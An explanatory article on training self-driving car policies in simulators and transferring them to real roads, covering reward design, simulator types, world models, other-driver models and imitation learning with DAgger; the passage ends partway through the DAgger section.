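# Training self-driving systems in simulation and transferring what they learn to real roads

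## What a driving policy is and why it is trained in simulation

A self-driving car uses sensors to measure its surroundings and onboard computers to turn those measurements into steering, throttle and braking. The driving policy is the part of the software that chooses what the car does next. It is a function whose input is what the system observes and whose output is a driving action or a planned path. Engineers can write this function by hand as a set of rules, but increasingly they train a neural network instead, either on recordings of human driving or by letting the network drive in simulated traffic and scoring the result. A policy trained in a simulator must later control a real car, and its developer will usually keep retraining it with data from real roads. Both the move to a real car and the retraining can change how the car behaves.

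### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a city street, and another car is stopped in the same lane 60 m ahead. The moving car's sensors respond first. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, combines three kinds of sensor. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar (ranging by laser) captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras let the system interpret signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds and works through rain and fog.

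Perception software merges these signals into a description of a stationary, car-sized object 60 m ahead in the same lane. Localisation software places the vehicle on its map, and prediction software estimates whether the object is about to move. The policy then picks a deceleration, or a trajectory (a series of future positions, each with a time) that ends behind the stopped car. A controller turns the trajectory into brake pressure. A fraction of a second later, the sensors register a smaller gap, and the cycle repeats.

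Most current research policies output trajectories, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026). Other software can check a trajectory for collisions, comfort and road edges before the car follows it, which is much harder to do with a bare steering or throttle command. Waymo's cars, for example, have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it.

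### Modular and end-to-end designs

The policy in the example received a list of objects, as it would in a modular system, where separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control. In an end-to-end system, the policy receives images, and training covers every step from sensor data to driving output. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one such network, which maps a camera image, some vehicle measurements and a navigation command such as "turn left" directly to an action.

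Modular systems are easier to debug. If the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, an engineer can check whether that vehicle appears in the logged list of detected objects. If it is missing, the fault is probably in perception. Otherwise, the fault is probably in the policy or something after it. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes this traceability as the main strength of the modular pipeline and poor interpretability as the critical weakness of end-to-end networks. However, the list can omit useful information. If it records only each object's position, size and speed, it leaves out flashing hazard lamps, from which a human driver would infer that the car ahead will not move off soon. An end-to-end policy can learn to use the lamps because they appear in the image. Guan and colleagues add that developers of perception modules tend to optimise detection scores that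 are only weakly related to good planning.

Few recent systems sit at either extreme. Many systems called "end-to-end" still compute objects, lanes or maps of free space as intermediate steps, and the term now mostly means that developers train those parts together to improve the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a mixture, in which components exchange both learned numerical features and explicit objects. Waymo objects to pure pixels-to-steering networks as black boxes, and it has criticised competitors for relying on single end-to-end systems (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells a rival design, but the academic surveys raise the same problem.

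The choice of input also determines what kind of simulator is needed. A policy that takes object lists as input can be trained in a simulator that computes only positions and speeds, while one that takes images needs a simulator that produces convincing images, which requires much more computation per simulated kilometre.

### Observation, action and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give a full example in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. Their group at the University of Tartu trains driving policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, and aims to run them on a real car there.

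The *state* is the complete situation at one moment, including where every road user is, how fast each one is moving, what the traffic lights show and how well the tyres grip. The *observation* is the part of the state that the policy receives, possibly with errors. In the Tartu simulator, it includes the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the 200 nearest pieces of road, and the car's own speed, size and next waypoints. Tyre friction is part of the state but not the observation, much as it would be on a real road.

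An *action* is the policy's output at each step. Every 0.1 seconds, the Tartu policy selects a steering angle and an acceleration from a short menu. The available accelerations are 0, ±1.33, ±2.67 and ±4 m/s². The *reward* is a number that the simulator returns after the step. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25. A collision brings a penalty that increases with the car's speed, and each step with an acceleration above 3 m/s² brings a small penalty for discomfort. Most of the reward weights vary between simulated drivers during training. For testing, Sisask and colleagues set the weights to their maximum, so a collision at 15 m/s subtracts 2.5 and an uncomfortable step subtracts 0.01.

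If the stopped car is 60 m ahead and the brakes act without delay, braking at 1.33 m/s² from 15 m/s takes 85 m, so the car hits the obstacle. Braking at 2.67 m/s² takes 42 m and incurs no comfort penalty. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 28 m, but the roughly 38 uncomfortable steps bring a penalty of about 0.38, more than the reward for a waypoint. The policy can therefore let the car travel about 18 m before braking without incurring a penalty. If it waits longer, it has to brake hard, and once the gap is below 28 m, no available braking action prevents the crash. The reward has no term for stopped cars, so if the policy learns to brake early and moderately, it does so because drives with that braking score higher.

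In *MILER* (2026), also meant for real vehicles, the action sets the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the change in steering rate, which makes for smoother driving. Every positive part of the reward is proportional to progress along the route. A car waiting behind an obstacle therefore earns nothing positive, so penalties or the prospect of later progress have to make waiting better than pushing on. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) found that observations, actions and rewards vary widely across about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so two policies described as "trained with reinforcement learning" may have been optimised for quite different things.

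The formal frame is a Markov decision process, which Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define by five components: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the policy has acted, the reward, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. The policy has the symbol π. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

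J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over everything that chance can vary, such as the behaviour of other drivers or noise in the sensors. In words, the policy should collect as much reward as possible over the whole drive, on average, with later rewards counting for less than early ones.

The discount factor γ affects how early the policy learns to brake. At 15 m/s the stopped car is four seconds away, or 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. A collision penalty 40 steps ahead keeps 67% of its weight in the sum with γ = 0.99, but only 1.5% with γ = 0.9, so slowing down now to avoid the collision barely raises the sum at the lower value.

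### Imitation learning, and two ways to test

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. It needs no reward and no crashes, and recordings are plentiful. Guan and colleagues say it is still the dominant method for end-to-end systems. Its weakness is that competent drivers brake in good time, so the recordings contain very few scenes in which a car travelling at full speed is 25 m from a stopped one. A policy that brakes slightly late ends up in such a scene, where it has few examples to copy. It then makes a larger error, which takes it even further from the situations in the data.

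An open-loop test feeds the policy recorded observations and measures how far its proposed path at each moment lies from the one the human driver took. The policy never controls the car, so the test cannot show whether it would recover from its own mistakes. The test can also reward a shortcut. If the recorded driver is already braking for a stopped car, the deceleration predicts the next half-second of motion quite well, so a network can score highly while making little use of the stopped car in the image.

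In closed loop, the policy's own actions affect what it observes next. If it brakes late, the next observation shows a smaller gap. The same is true on a real road, and a simulator can reproduce this. There are also intermediate cases, such as a replay in which the surrounding traffic moves but ignores the tested car. Waymo calls this "open-loop simulation", while Guan and colleagues call it non-reactive. Such a replay may be adequate for representing a parked car, but it is misleading for a driver behind who would have braked too.

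### Why the trial and error happens in a simulator

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing actions that turned out well with actions that turned out badly, so the bad ones have to occur. An untrained network outputs accelerations more or less at random, and the collision penalty can shape its behaviour only after collisions. Da and colleagues write that this kind of learning stays mainly inside simulators because of the consequences of harmful actions and the shortage of real data. On a real road, a safety driver could interrupt the worst attempts, but this would also remove the outcomes that the policy was supposed to learn from.

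Dangerous events are also rare, and nobody can produce one on demand on a public street. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, says in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that scenario tests give assurance for common situations but work less well for rare ones, because data are scarce. It adds that synthetic data can fill part of this gap, at the risk of introducing new biases. In a simulator, an engineer can run the stopped-car scene a thousand times, varying the gap, the speeds and the oncoming traffic slightly each time, and include the versions that end badly.

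Simulation can also supply far more driving experience. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in a single run of Gigaflow, Apple's traffic simulator. That is about five times the 200 million miles (320 million kilometres) that Waymo reports for its entire driverless history. A kilometre in a simplified world is surely worth less than a real one. A method that needed fewer kilometres would weaken this reason for using simulation, but it would not solve the problem of crashes.

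Recordings also avoid the danger, but they contain only what the driver did. They cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked a second later, and reinforcement learning depends on such comparisons. Road experience is still necessary even with a simulator. Waymo, which has an interest in promoting its simulator, maintains that no amount of simulation can replace miles driven without a human in the car.

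### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator and how it performs on real roads. Da and colleagues write it as a subtraction:

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here ψ is any measure of performance, applied in the same way in the simulator (s) and in reality (r). If a policy stopped safely in 998 of 1,000 simulated approaches to a stationary car and in 990 of 1,000 real ones, the gap on that measure would be 0.8 percentage points. The same policy could have a much wider gap in passenger comfort, so a gap means little unless the measure is stated.

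Da and colleagues trace the gap to four components of the decision process. Real sensors may detect the stopped car half a second late (a gap in observation). Real brakes take time to respond, while many simulators apply actions instantly (a gap in action). The same brake command may produce a longer stop on a real road than in simulation (a gap in transition). The simulated reward may omit something that passengers or regulators care about (a gap in reward). *Physical AI* (2026) adds another cause, which is that training may never have covered situations the system later meets, such as a car lying across two lanes.

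Closed-loop driving makes each of these worse. If the policy detects an obstacle half a second late at 15 m/s, the car travels 7.5 m further before it can react, and every later decision starts closer to the obstacle than it would have in the simulator. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports an observation gap of this kind in practice. Its policy was trained in CARLA on complete top-down images of the scene, and it performed far worse than the adapted system when given a real vehicle's observations without adaptation. Evidence from real cars is generally limited. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, notes that most work on reinforcement learning for driving has stayed in simulation or open-loop evaluation.

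### Fixed versions, offline updates and online learning

People can mean quite different things when they say a self-driving car "learns". A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a fixed released version of a policy, the parameters stay the same while customers use it, so even a thousand encounters with stopped cars have no lasting effect on how it handles the next one.

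A fixed version can still react to recent events. One of the Tartu networks has a recurrent layer, a form of memory that carries information from one step to the next. A policy of that type could brake, detect that the car is slowing less than usual, and brake harder without changing its parameters. This adjustment happens within a drive and is lost when the memory resets.

In an offline update, the developer retrains the policy away from the road, tests the result, and releases a new fixed version. Waymo, for example, says it collects examples of poor driving from its fleet, trains on improved alternatives, and deploys the new version only after simulation and a safety review. The parameters in each car stay the same until the new release arrives.

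Online learning changes the policy's parameters while the vehicle is in use. A car that skidded towards a stopped vehicle in the morning might brake earlier that afternoon, without any engineer having tested the altered policy. The policies in two cars of the same model would also become increasingly different, so testing one car would become less useful for predicting how the other behaves.

Vehicle approval applies to a specific version of the software. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, guidance before the United Nations forum for vehicle regulation recommends that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. When a UN working party discussed online learning in September 2022, the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval must itself be approved, according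 to excerpts in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*. An offline update can meet this requirement because it produces a definite version to examine, but a car that changed its braking policy on every drive would produce new versions faster than any authority could examine them.

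## How simulators generate roads, traffic and sensor data

A driving simulator advances in short steps, typically ten per simulated second. At each step, it takes the policy's action, moves the policy's car and the other road users, and computes the next observation. Simulators differ in how much detail they compute. Some track only boxes on a map, while others calculate the forces on each wheel or produce the images that a car's cameras would record. The extra detail adds computing time, which matters because a single training run can take more than a billion steps.

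### Cars as boxes on a map

Object-level simulators represent each road user as a rectangle with a position, heading, speed and size. Waymo's *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) is a typical example. Its input is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of more than 100,000 nine-second traffic scenes that perception software has already converted into objects and road lines. Waymax uses the first second of a scene to place the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, then simulates the rest.

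At each step, Waymax calculates a new position for every object it controls. It records a collision if the rectangles representing two objects overlap when viewed from above, and an off-road event if a vehicle crosses a road edge. It gives the policy a list of numbers for the positions of other road users relative to the policy's own car, along with nearby points on the road, but produces no images.

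GPUDrive, a simulator described by Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024), works on the same scenes. A scene with 100 road users has 4,950 pairs that might collide, so to save time GPUDrive discards the pairs that are far apart and checks only the rest. It also deletes redundant points along straight roads, which shrinks the maps by a factor of 10 to 15. GPUDrive can imitate lidar by tracing rays from the car to boxes that represent surrounding objects. However, all the boxes have the same height, so the simulated lidar cannot detect anything over the bonnet of another car, though a real one often could.

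PufferDrive is a more recent simulator of this type, written in C for speed. In the version that *Comfort by Construction* (2026) uses, a vehicle disappears when it collides, leaves the road or reaches its goal, so a policy trained this way gets no practice at avoiding wrecks. Errors in the data also cause problems. Kazemkhani and colleagues found that about 2% of the goals in their scenes were unreachable, for example because the dataset labelled a car park exit as an impassable road edge.

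Published speeds for these simulators can overstate how fast training runs. Kazemkhani and colleagues report over a million steps per second for GPUDrive, but their training code processes 30 million steps an hour on a consumer graphics processor (GPU), or about 8,300 per second. Training is slower because the computer must also run the policy network and update its parameters. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports over a million steps per second for simulation in PufferDrive and about 46,000 for training on a single NVIDIA T4 GPU. Even at the lower rate, a run of 1.5 billion steps took only about nine hours. Speed also depends on hardware. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 390,000 steps per second for PufferDrive 2.0 on a newer GPU.

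### The bicycle model

Most object-level simulators move cars with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. A common version is:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ cos(θₜ) Δt

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ sin(θₜ) Δt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (vₜ / L) tan(δₜ) Δt

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ Δt

x and y give the car's position, θ is its heading, v its speed, δ the angle of the front wheels, a the acceleration, L the distance between the axles and Δt the length of a step. The first two lines move the car in the direction it is pointing. The third updates its heading, which changes faster at higher speeds and larger steering angles, and the fourth changes its speed by exactly the amount the policy commanded.

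The bicycle model's equations leave out mass, tyres, suspension and brake delay. In the earlier example of a stopped car, braking at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s took 28 m. The model gives the same 28 m on dry asphalt, wet leaves and ice. On a surface where the tyres allow only 3 m/s², a real car would need 37.5 m. A policy trained with this model therefore gains no advantage from braking earlier in the rain, even if its observation includes the weather.

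Steering has the same problem. A simulated car with 2.8 m between its axles, travelling at 15 m/s with its front wheels turned by 5°, follows a curve that requires a sideways acceleration of about 7 m/s². Good tyres on a dry road might just provide this. On a wet road a real car would probably slide wide, but the simulated car follows the same curve.

Simulators can limit how vehicles move, but these limits do not necessarily represent tyre grip. Waymax flags any acceleration above 6 m/s² as infeasible. Fu and colleagues chose that number because it was roughly the highest in their recordings, so it reflects how hard people braked and accelerated on those drives. GPUDrive also offers a simpler model in which turning does not depend on the vehicle's length, so a lorry turns like a small car. Its advantage is that the simulator can run the equations backwards to find the steering and acceleration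 that would reproduce a recorded human path. Imitation learning needs those actions as examples.

### Generating traffic from a map

Recorded scenes are mostly routine driving. TerraZero, which the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition presented in July 2026, keeps the road map from a recording and replaces the traffic. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) uses maps from the Waymo dataset, four cities in nuPlan (another public collection of recorded driving) and five artificial towns made for CARLA.

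At the start of each 25.6-second episode, TerraZero places a random number of vehicles of random sizes on the lanes and gives each a destination further along the road network. It can then add parked cars, roadworks marked with cones, groups of crashed vehicles, and pedestrians who cross at or between crossings. The default traffic lights change independently of one another, so the policy cannot rely on a familiar sequence. TerraZero also multiplies each vehicle's throttle response, steering response, acceleration limit and top speed by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5.

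Wu and colleagues report 1.3 million steps per second on one server GPU. On their own set-up, they measured 745,000 steps per second for PufferDrive and 22,000 for GPUDrive. They have a stake in the result, but their low figure for GPUDrive is at least consistent with the training speed its developers published.

The resulting policy scored 94.19 out of 100 on val14, a simulated test of ordinary city driving, slightly above Apple's Gigaflow policy at 93.8. Its lead was larger on InterPlan, a test with roadworks, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians, where it scored 70.87 against 63.66 for the best earlier planner. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the generated hazards and acknowledge that InterPlan's scenes resemble those the policy had practised. The result is therefore good evidence that generated hazards prepare a policy for similar ones, but weaker evidence that they prepare it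 for hazards nobody thought to generate.

Wu and colleagues also trained separate policies on different sets of maps and tested each policy on the other sets. The policy trained only on the five artificial towns came within 0.018 of the best average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the randomisation matters more than the maps. The choice of maps did make little difference, but every policy had the same kind of randomisation, so the experiment cannot show how much the randomisation contributed.

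TerraZero is more detailed than most object-level simulators. For example, it adds tyre cornering forces for trucks, although cars still use a bicycle model. Wu and colleagues list tyre friction and suspension among the differences between simulated and real vehicles that randomisation does not fully resolve. TerraZero needs detailed lane maps, and it gives the policy exact object positions, which a real perception system cannot do.

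### Physics engines

A physics engine calculates motion from forces. Its inputs include the car's mass, spring stiffness and tyre grip, and a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. The open-source simulator CARLA combines such an engine with computer-game graphics.

When the policy brakes, a typical vehicle model calculates how much load each wheel carries. The suspension acts as a spring with a damper, so the load depends on how far the spring is compressed and how quickly that is changing. The largest force a tyre can supply is this load times the friction coefficient μ. The physics engine adds up the forces, divides by the car's mass to get its acceleration, and updates its speed and position. Under braking the car pitches forward, which shifts load from the rear tyres to the front ones. If two vehicles touch, the engine calculates how they push each other, whereas an object-level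 simulator usually just records that their boxes overlap.

This type of simulator can give the policy simulated camera images, lidar points and other sensor data, so it suits end-to-end systems. Its main drawback is that it is slow. Wu and colleagues say CARLA runs at tens of frames per second. At 30 frames per second, with one learning car in one copy of the simulator, 1.5 billion steps would take about 19 months. Developers can run many copies at once, but Sisask and colleagues still consider such simulators less suitable for large-scale reinforcement learning, and they trained their Tartu policies in PufferDrive.

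More detailed physics is not necessarily more accurate. If an engineer guesses the tyre grip or spring stiffness, the simulated stopping distance is unreliable. Hand-built scenes also have simplified surfaces and lighting, and a policy trained on images of them may rely on features that real camera images lack.

### Rebuilding recorded drives

Another way to get realistic images is to start from real ones. 3D Gaussian splatting builds a scene out of a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, known as Gaussians, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. An optimisation program adjusts the blobs until the pictures they produce match the recorded camera images. The simulator can then move the virtual camera and render the scene from a new position. For each pixel it calculates

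C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ<ᵢ (1 − αⱼ)

where C is the pixel's colour, cᵢ is the colour of blob i, αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, and the blobs are in order from nearest to farthest. Each blob contributes its own colour, dimmed by whatever lies in front of it.

This formula also helps explain why the images get worse away from the recorded path. The optimisation checks only that the sum is right along the lines of sight the cameras recorded, so a blob at the wrong distance can still produce the correct pixel from the cameras' positions. If the virtual car moves 2 m to the side, the blob appears in the wrong place, and surfaces smear or float. Some surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van, never appeared in any image, so the program has no data to reconstruct them from.

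*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such reconstructions to train an end-to-end policy. The team, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, started with 2,000 hours of human driving. They first trained the network to recognise lanes and road users, then to imitate the human drivers. For the last stage they picked 4,305 short recordings of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and built a separate reconstruction of each. They used 3,968 for reinforcement learning and kept 337 for testing.

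In the last stage, the policy receives camera images and chooses how far to move forwards and sideways over the next half-second. A bicycle model moves the car, the simulator renders the new camera views, and the other road users follow their recorded paths. The policy receives a penalty if the car hits something, strays more than 2 m from the human driver's path or points more than 40° away from the human driver's heading. The episode then ends, because the rendered images usually become too noisy for useful training. The policy can therefore learn to slow down or make small steering corrections, but not to swerve into the next lane.

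The policy collided in 8.9% of the test scenes, compared with 27.0% for the best of three other systems trained only by imitation. A fairer comparison is with the same network trained only by imitation in the last training stage as well, which collided in 22.9%. Using only reinforcement learning in that stage lowered the rate to 14.3%, and mixing four reinforcement learning steps with each imitation step lowered it to 8.9%. The policy's forward motion was somewhat less smooth than with imitation alone.

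These results show that trial and error in reconstructed scenes can reduce collisions in other reconstructed scenes. Some of the improvement may come from the policy getting used to rendered images, which the imitation-only versions had not trained on. Gao and colleagues report no test on a real car. Their equations set the car's speed directly from the chosen movement, with no limit on how quickly the speed can change, so the results provide little information about braking distances. Gao and colleagues write that the rendered images are still weak for pedestrians, in low light and from views the cameras never recorded.

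According to Gao and colleagues, Gaussian splatting renders much faster than earlier neural reconstructions, which made this kind of training practical. It still takes far more computation than updating a list of boxes. Gao's team ran 32 simulations in parallel, while GPUDrive can run hundreds or thousands on one GPU.

*Pictura* (2026) uses less computation to generate images. It adds a renderer to a simulator based on PufferDrive and draws road users as coloured blocks from each driver's viewpoint. This gives the policy a realistic perspective, in which nearby cars hide those behind them, but no realistic textures or lighting.

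### World models

A world model is a neural network that generates sensor data step by step, predicting each new image from recent images and the car's next movement. It learns from video how scenes usually change, so it can fill in surfaces that no camera recorded.

Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and lidar data. Its example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant on the road and a lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

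Engineers can control the Waymo World Model in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions, for instance to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights or the behaviour of other road users. They can also use written instructions to change the weather or time of day, or to create an entirely new scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

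Waymo says its model keeps images realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting does not. The announcement supports this with example videos and interactive lidar scenes but gives no benchmark results. It does not report, for example, how often objects vanish or change shape, or whether the simulated car moves as far as its actions should take it. A convincing video of a car braking on snow could still show the wrong stopping distance. Waymo acknowledges that long simulations are harder to compute and keep stable. It says a more efficient version needs dramatically less computation but gives no figure.

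Other developers have built driving world models, such as GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve published in 2023. The US company comma.ai, which makes the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, has provided the most detailed evidence on how a policy trained inside a world model drives real cars.

### comma.ai's two simulators

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of training a policy in two simulators. The policy receives camera images and outputs how sharply to turn and how much to accelerate. A separate vehicle model converts these outputs into movement, accounting for effects such as wind and a delay before the steering responds.

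The first simulator uses reprojection, which estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image and redraws those points as they would appear from a slightly different position. This works for small movements, usually under 4 m. Larger movements reveal areas hidden in the original image, and the software has to fill them in. Errors in the estimated distances also distort the image, and at night reflections and headlight beams look wrong because the method does not calculate how light travels.

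The policy can learn to steer using these flaws instead of the lane markings. Suppose the simulator moves the car half a metre to the left of the path the human drove, so the correct response is to steer right. The redrawn image contains smears whose size and direction depend on the shift, and the policy can learn to steer right whenever it detects that pattern. Camera images from a real road have no such smears, so a policy that depended on them would fail to correct its position there.

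Goff and colleagues responded by limiting how much information the image-processing network can pass to the part that chooses the action. During training, they add random noise to the network's output, which limits it to roughly 700 bits. Because the network learns to identify lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, it should keep those features within this limit and lose the subtle smears. The remedy is plausible, but the paper does not compare policies with and without it, so its effect is unclear.

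The second simulator is a world model. The main version has 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute driving videos, about 6,700 hours. It starts with two seconds of real video and generates five small images per simulated second. It also receives one second of video from later in the same recording, so it has to generate a sequence that leads towards what really happened. The model also outputs a path from the car's current position back to that future, and the policy learns to copy it.

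Both methods are forms of closed-loop imitation learning. The policy practises recovering from its own errors, but it learns from a recommended path instead of a reward. The baseline was a purely open-loop policy.

| Test | Open-loop training | Reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
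| Average error against recorded paths | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The first two tests were run in closed loop in MetaDrive, a separate simulator. The policy trained in open loop failed most of them and drove worst of the three, even though it matched the recorded human paths most closely.

comma.ai then released both closed-loop policies to openpilot users. Over about two months, a group of 500 users made 47,047 trips with the reprojection policy and 40,026 with the world-model policy. The system was active for 48.1% of the distance with the first and 52.5% with the second. These policies controlled only the steering. Conventional adaptive cruise control, using radar and detection of the car ahead, handled speed and braking.

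This is unusually direct evidence that a policy trained in a world model can steer real cars. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it measures how much drivers used a system they had to supervise throughout. Drivers may also have switched it off for reasons unrelated to its steering. The 4-point difference is too small to show that the world model is the better training method, particularly since Goff and colleagues do not say whether the two sets of trips covered similar roads.

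They also found that their world model did not fully follow its inputs. When they entered a command to move the car half a metre sideways, the generated images showed a smaller movement. A similar error in braking could be serious, because the policy might learn from images in which the gap to the car ahead closes too slowly.

### Moving the other road users

Every simulator also needs a way to decide what the other drivers do. The simplest method is replay, which moves them along their recorded paths regardless of what the policy's car does.

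Suppose the policy's car is travelling at 12 m/s and changes lanes 15 m in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. In the recording, the original driver stayed in the other lane, so the driver behind had no reason to slow down. The replayed car continues at 15 m/s and hits the policy's car after five seconds. A real driver could have avoided this by braking gently at about 0.9 m/s², which would leave a 10 m gap when the speeds matched.

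The simulator records a collision and penalises the policy for a lane change that would have been ordinary in real traffic. After many such episodes, the policy may avoid any gap that requires slight cooperation from another driver, or accelerate hard after every lane change. RAD's training method could strengthen the second tendency because it encourages acceleration when a collision comes from behind, even though the cars behind are only replaying a recording.

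Replay can also make a policy too bold. If the original driver changed lanes and the driver behind made room, the car behind will slow down at the same moment in the replay, even if the policy's car stays in its lane. The policy could learn that gaps open by themselves. Goff and colleagues call the general difficulty the counterfactual problem.

Hand-written rules allow the other cars to react. A common choice is the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula that traffic researchers published in 2000. It sets a following car's acceleration to

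a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap s* depends on a minimum distance s₀, a preferred time gap T, a maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. The car accelerates on an open road and slows down when the actual gap is smaller than the desired one.

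In the same lane change, the IDM car no longer hits the policy's car, but it brakes too hard. With v₀ = 15 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the desired gap is about 40 m. The actual gap is 15 m, so the formula gives a deceleration of about 7.3 m/s², roughly eight times what the situation requires. A policy trained among such cars could learn that cutting in is always safe because the traffic behind will brake as hard as necessary.

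IDM cars are also predictable. In Waymax they keep to their recorded paths and change only their speed, so they cannot steer around an obstacle. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that a policy trained with only this one type of driver rarely encounters the varied and sometimes aggressive behaviour of real traffic. Fu and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning can overfit to simulated drivers, meaning the policy exploits their particular habits. To reduce this, TerraZero mixes cautious, normal and assertive IDM drivers, and sometimes changes a driver's style during an episode.

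Some developers combine replayed and IDM traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy trained on equal numbers of scenes with each. This keeps the policy from relying entirely on either kind of driver, but neither can negotiate over a gap as two people might.

Learned models can in principle do this. One approach trains a network on recordings to predict how each road user will move, then uses the network to control them. Wu and colleagues, whose own system does not use such networks, argue that the networks reproduce recorded traffic well but often react poorly to the policy's car, especially in longer simulations. World models generate the other cars as part of the image. Comma.ai's version also steers each scene towards its recorded future, which probably limits how freely those cars can respond.

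Another approach is to train the other drivers by reinforcement learning. GPUDrive includes such drivers, which reached their goals 95% of the time in 1,000 training scenes. They can manoeuvre around one another instead of following a recorded path. However, Kazemkhani and colleagues describe them as extremely aggressive about reaching their goals and suggest using them as an unusually difficult test for other policies. In self-play, the other drivers are copies of the policy being trained, so their behaviour changes as the policy improves.

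## How a policy learns from simulated driving

A policy can learn by copying a driver or by trial and error, and some recent systems combine the two.

### How small errors grow

In imitation learning, a training program gives the network an observation from a recording, compares the network's action with the human driver's, and adjusts the parameters to make the human's action more likely. A small mistake, such as braking slightly late, can take the policy into situations that the recordings barely cover, where it makes larger mistakes.

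Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In situations taken from human drives, the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, so a first mistake at step t costs up to 1 on that step and on every later one, or T − t + 1 in total. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε. Adding up all the steps gives

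extra cost ≤ ε [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

which is never more than εT², the form in which researchers usually quote the bound. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be just εT.

At ten steps per second, a 20-second drive has 200 steps. With ε = 0.001, isolated mistakes would spoil 0.2 steps on average, while the worst case is 20.1 steps, about a tenth of the drive. Doubling the drive to 40 seconds doubles the average for isolated mistakes to 0.4 steps and roughly quadruples the worst case to 80.2.

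The bound describes the worst case, and the total in real driving is usually lower. A car that has drifted 10 cm can often return to its lane, and if the policy recovers from every mistake within k steps, the total is only about εkT. But recordings contain few examples of recovery to learn from, and comma.ai's open-loop policy usually failed to return to a good lane position.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, adds the missing examples. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published it in 2011. The procedure is a loop:

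1. Train a policy on recordings of an expert driver.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the existing data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

For example, if the policy tends to drift towards the kerb on its right, the dataset now includes a car in that position, with an instruction to steer left. After several rounds, the data covers most of the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost is then roughly uεT, so it grows in proportion to T instead of T². Here ε is now the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. DAgger therefore helps most with mistakes that an expert could repair. If the policy brakes so late that nobody could avoid the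 crash, u is still large.

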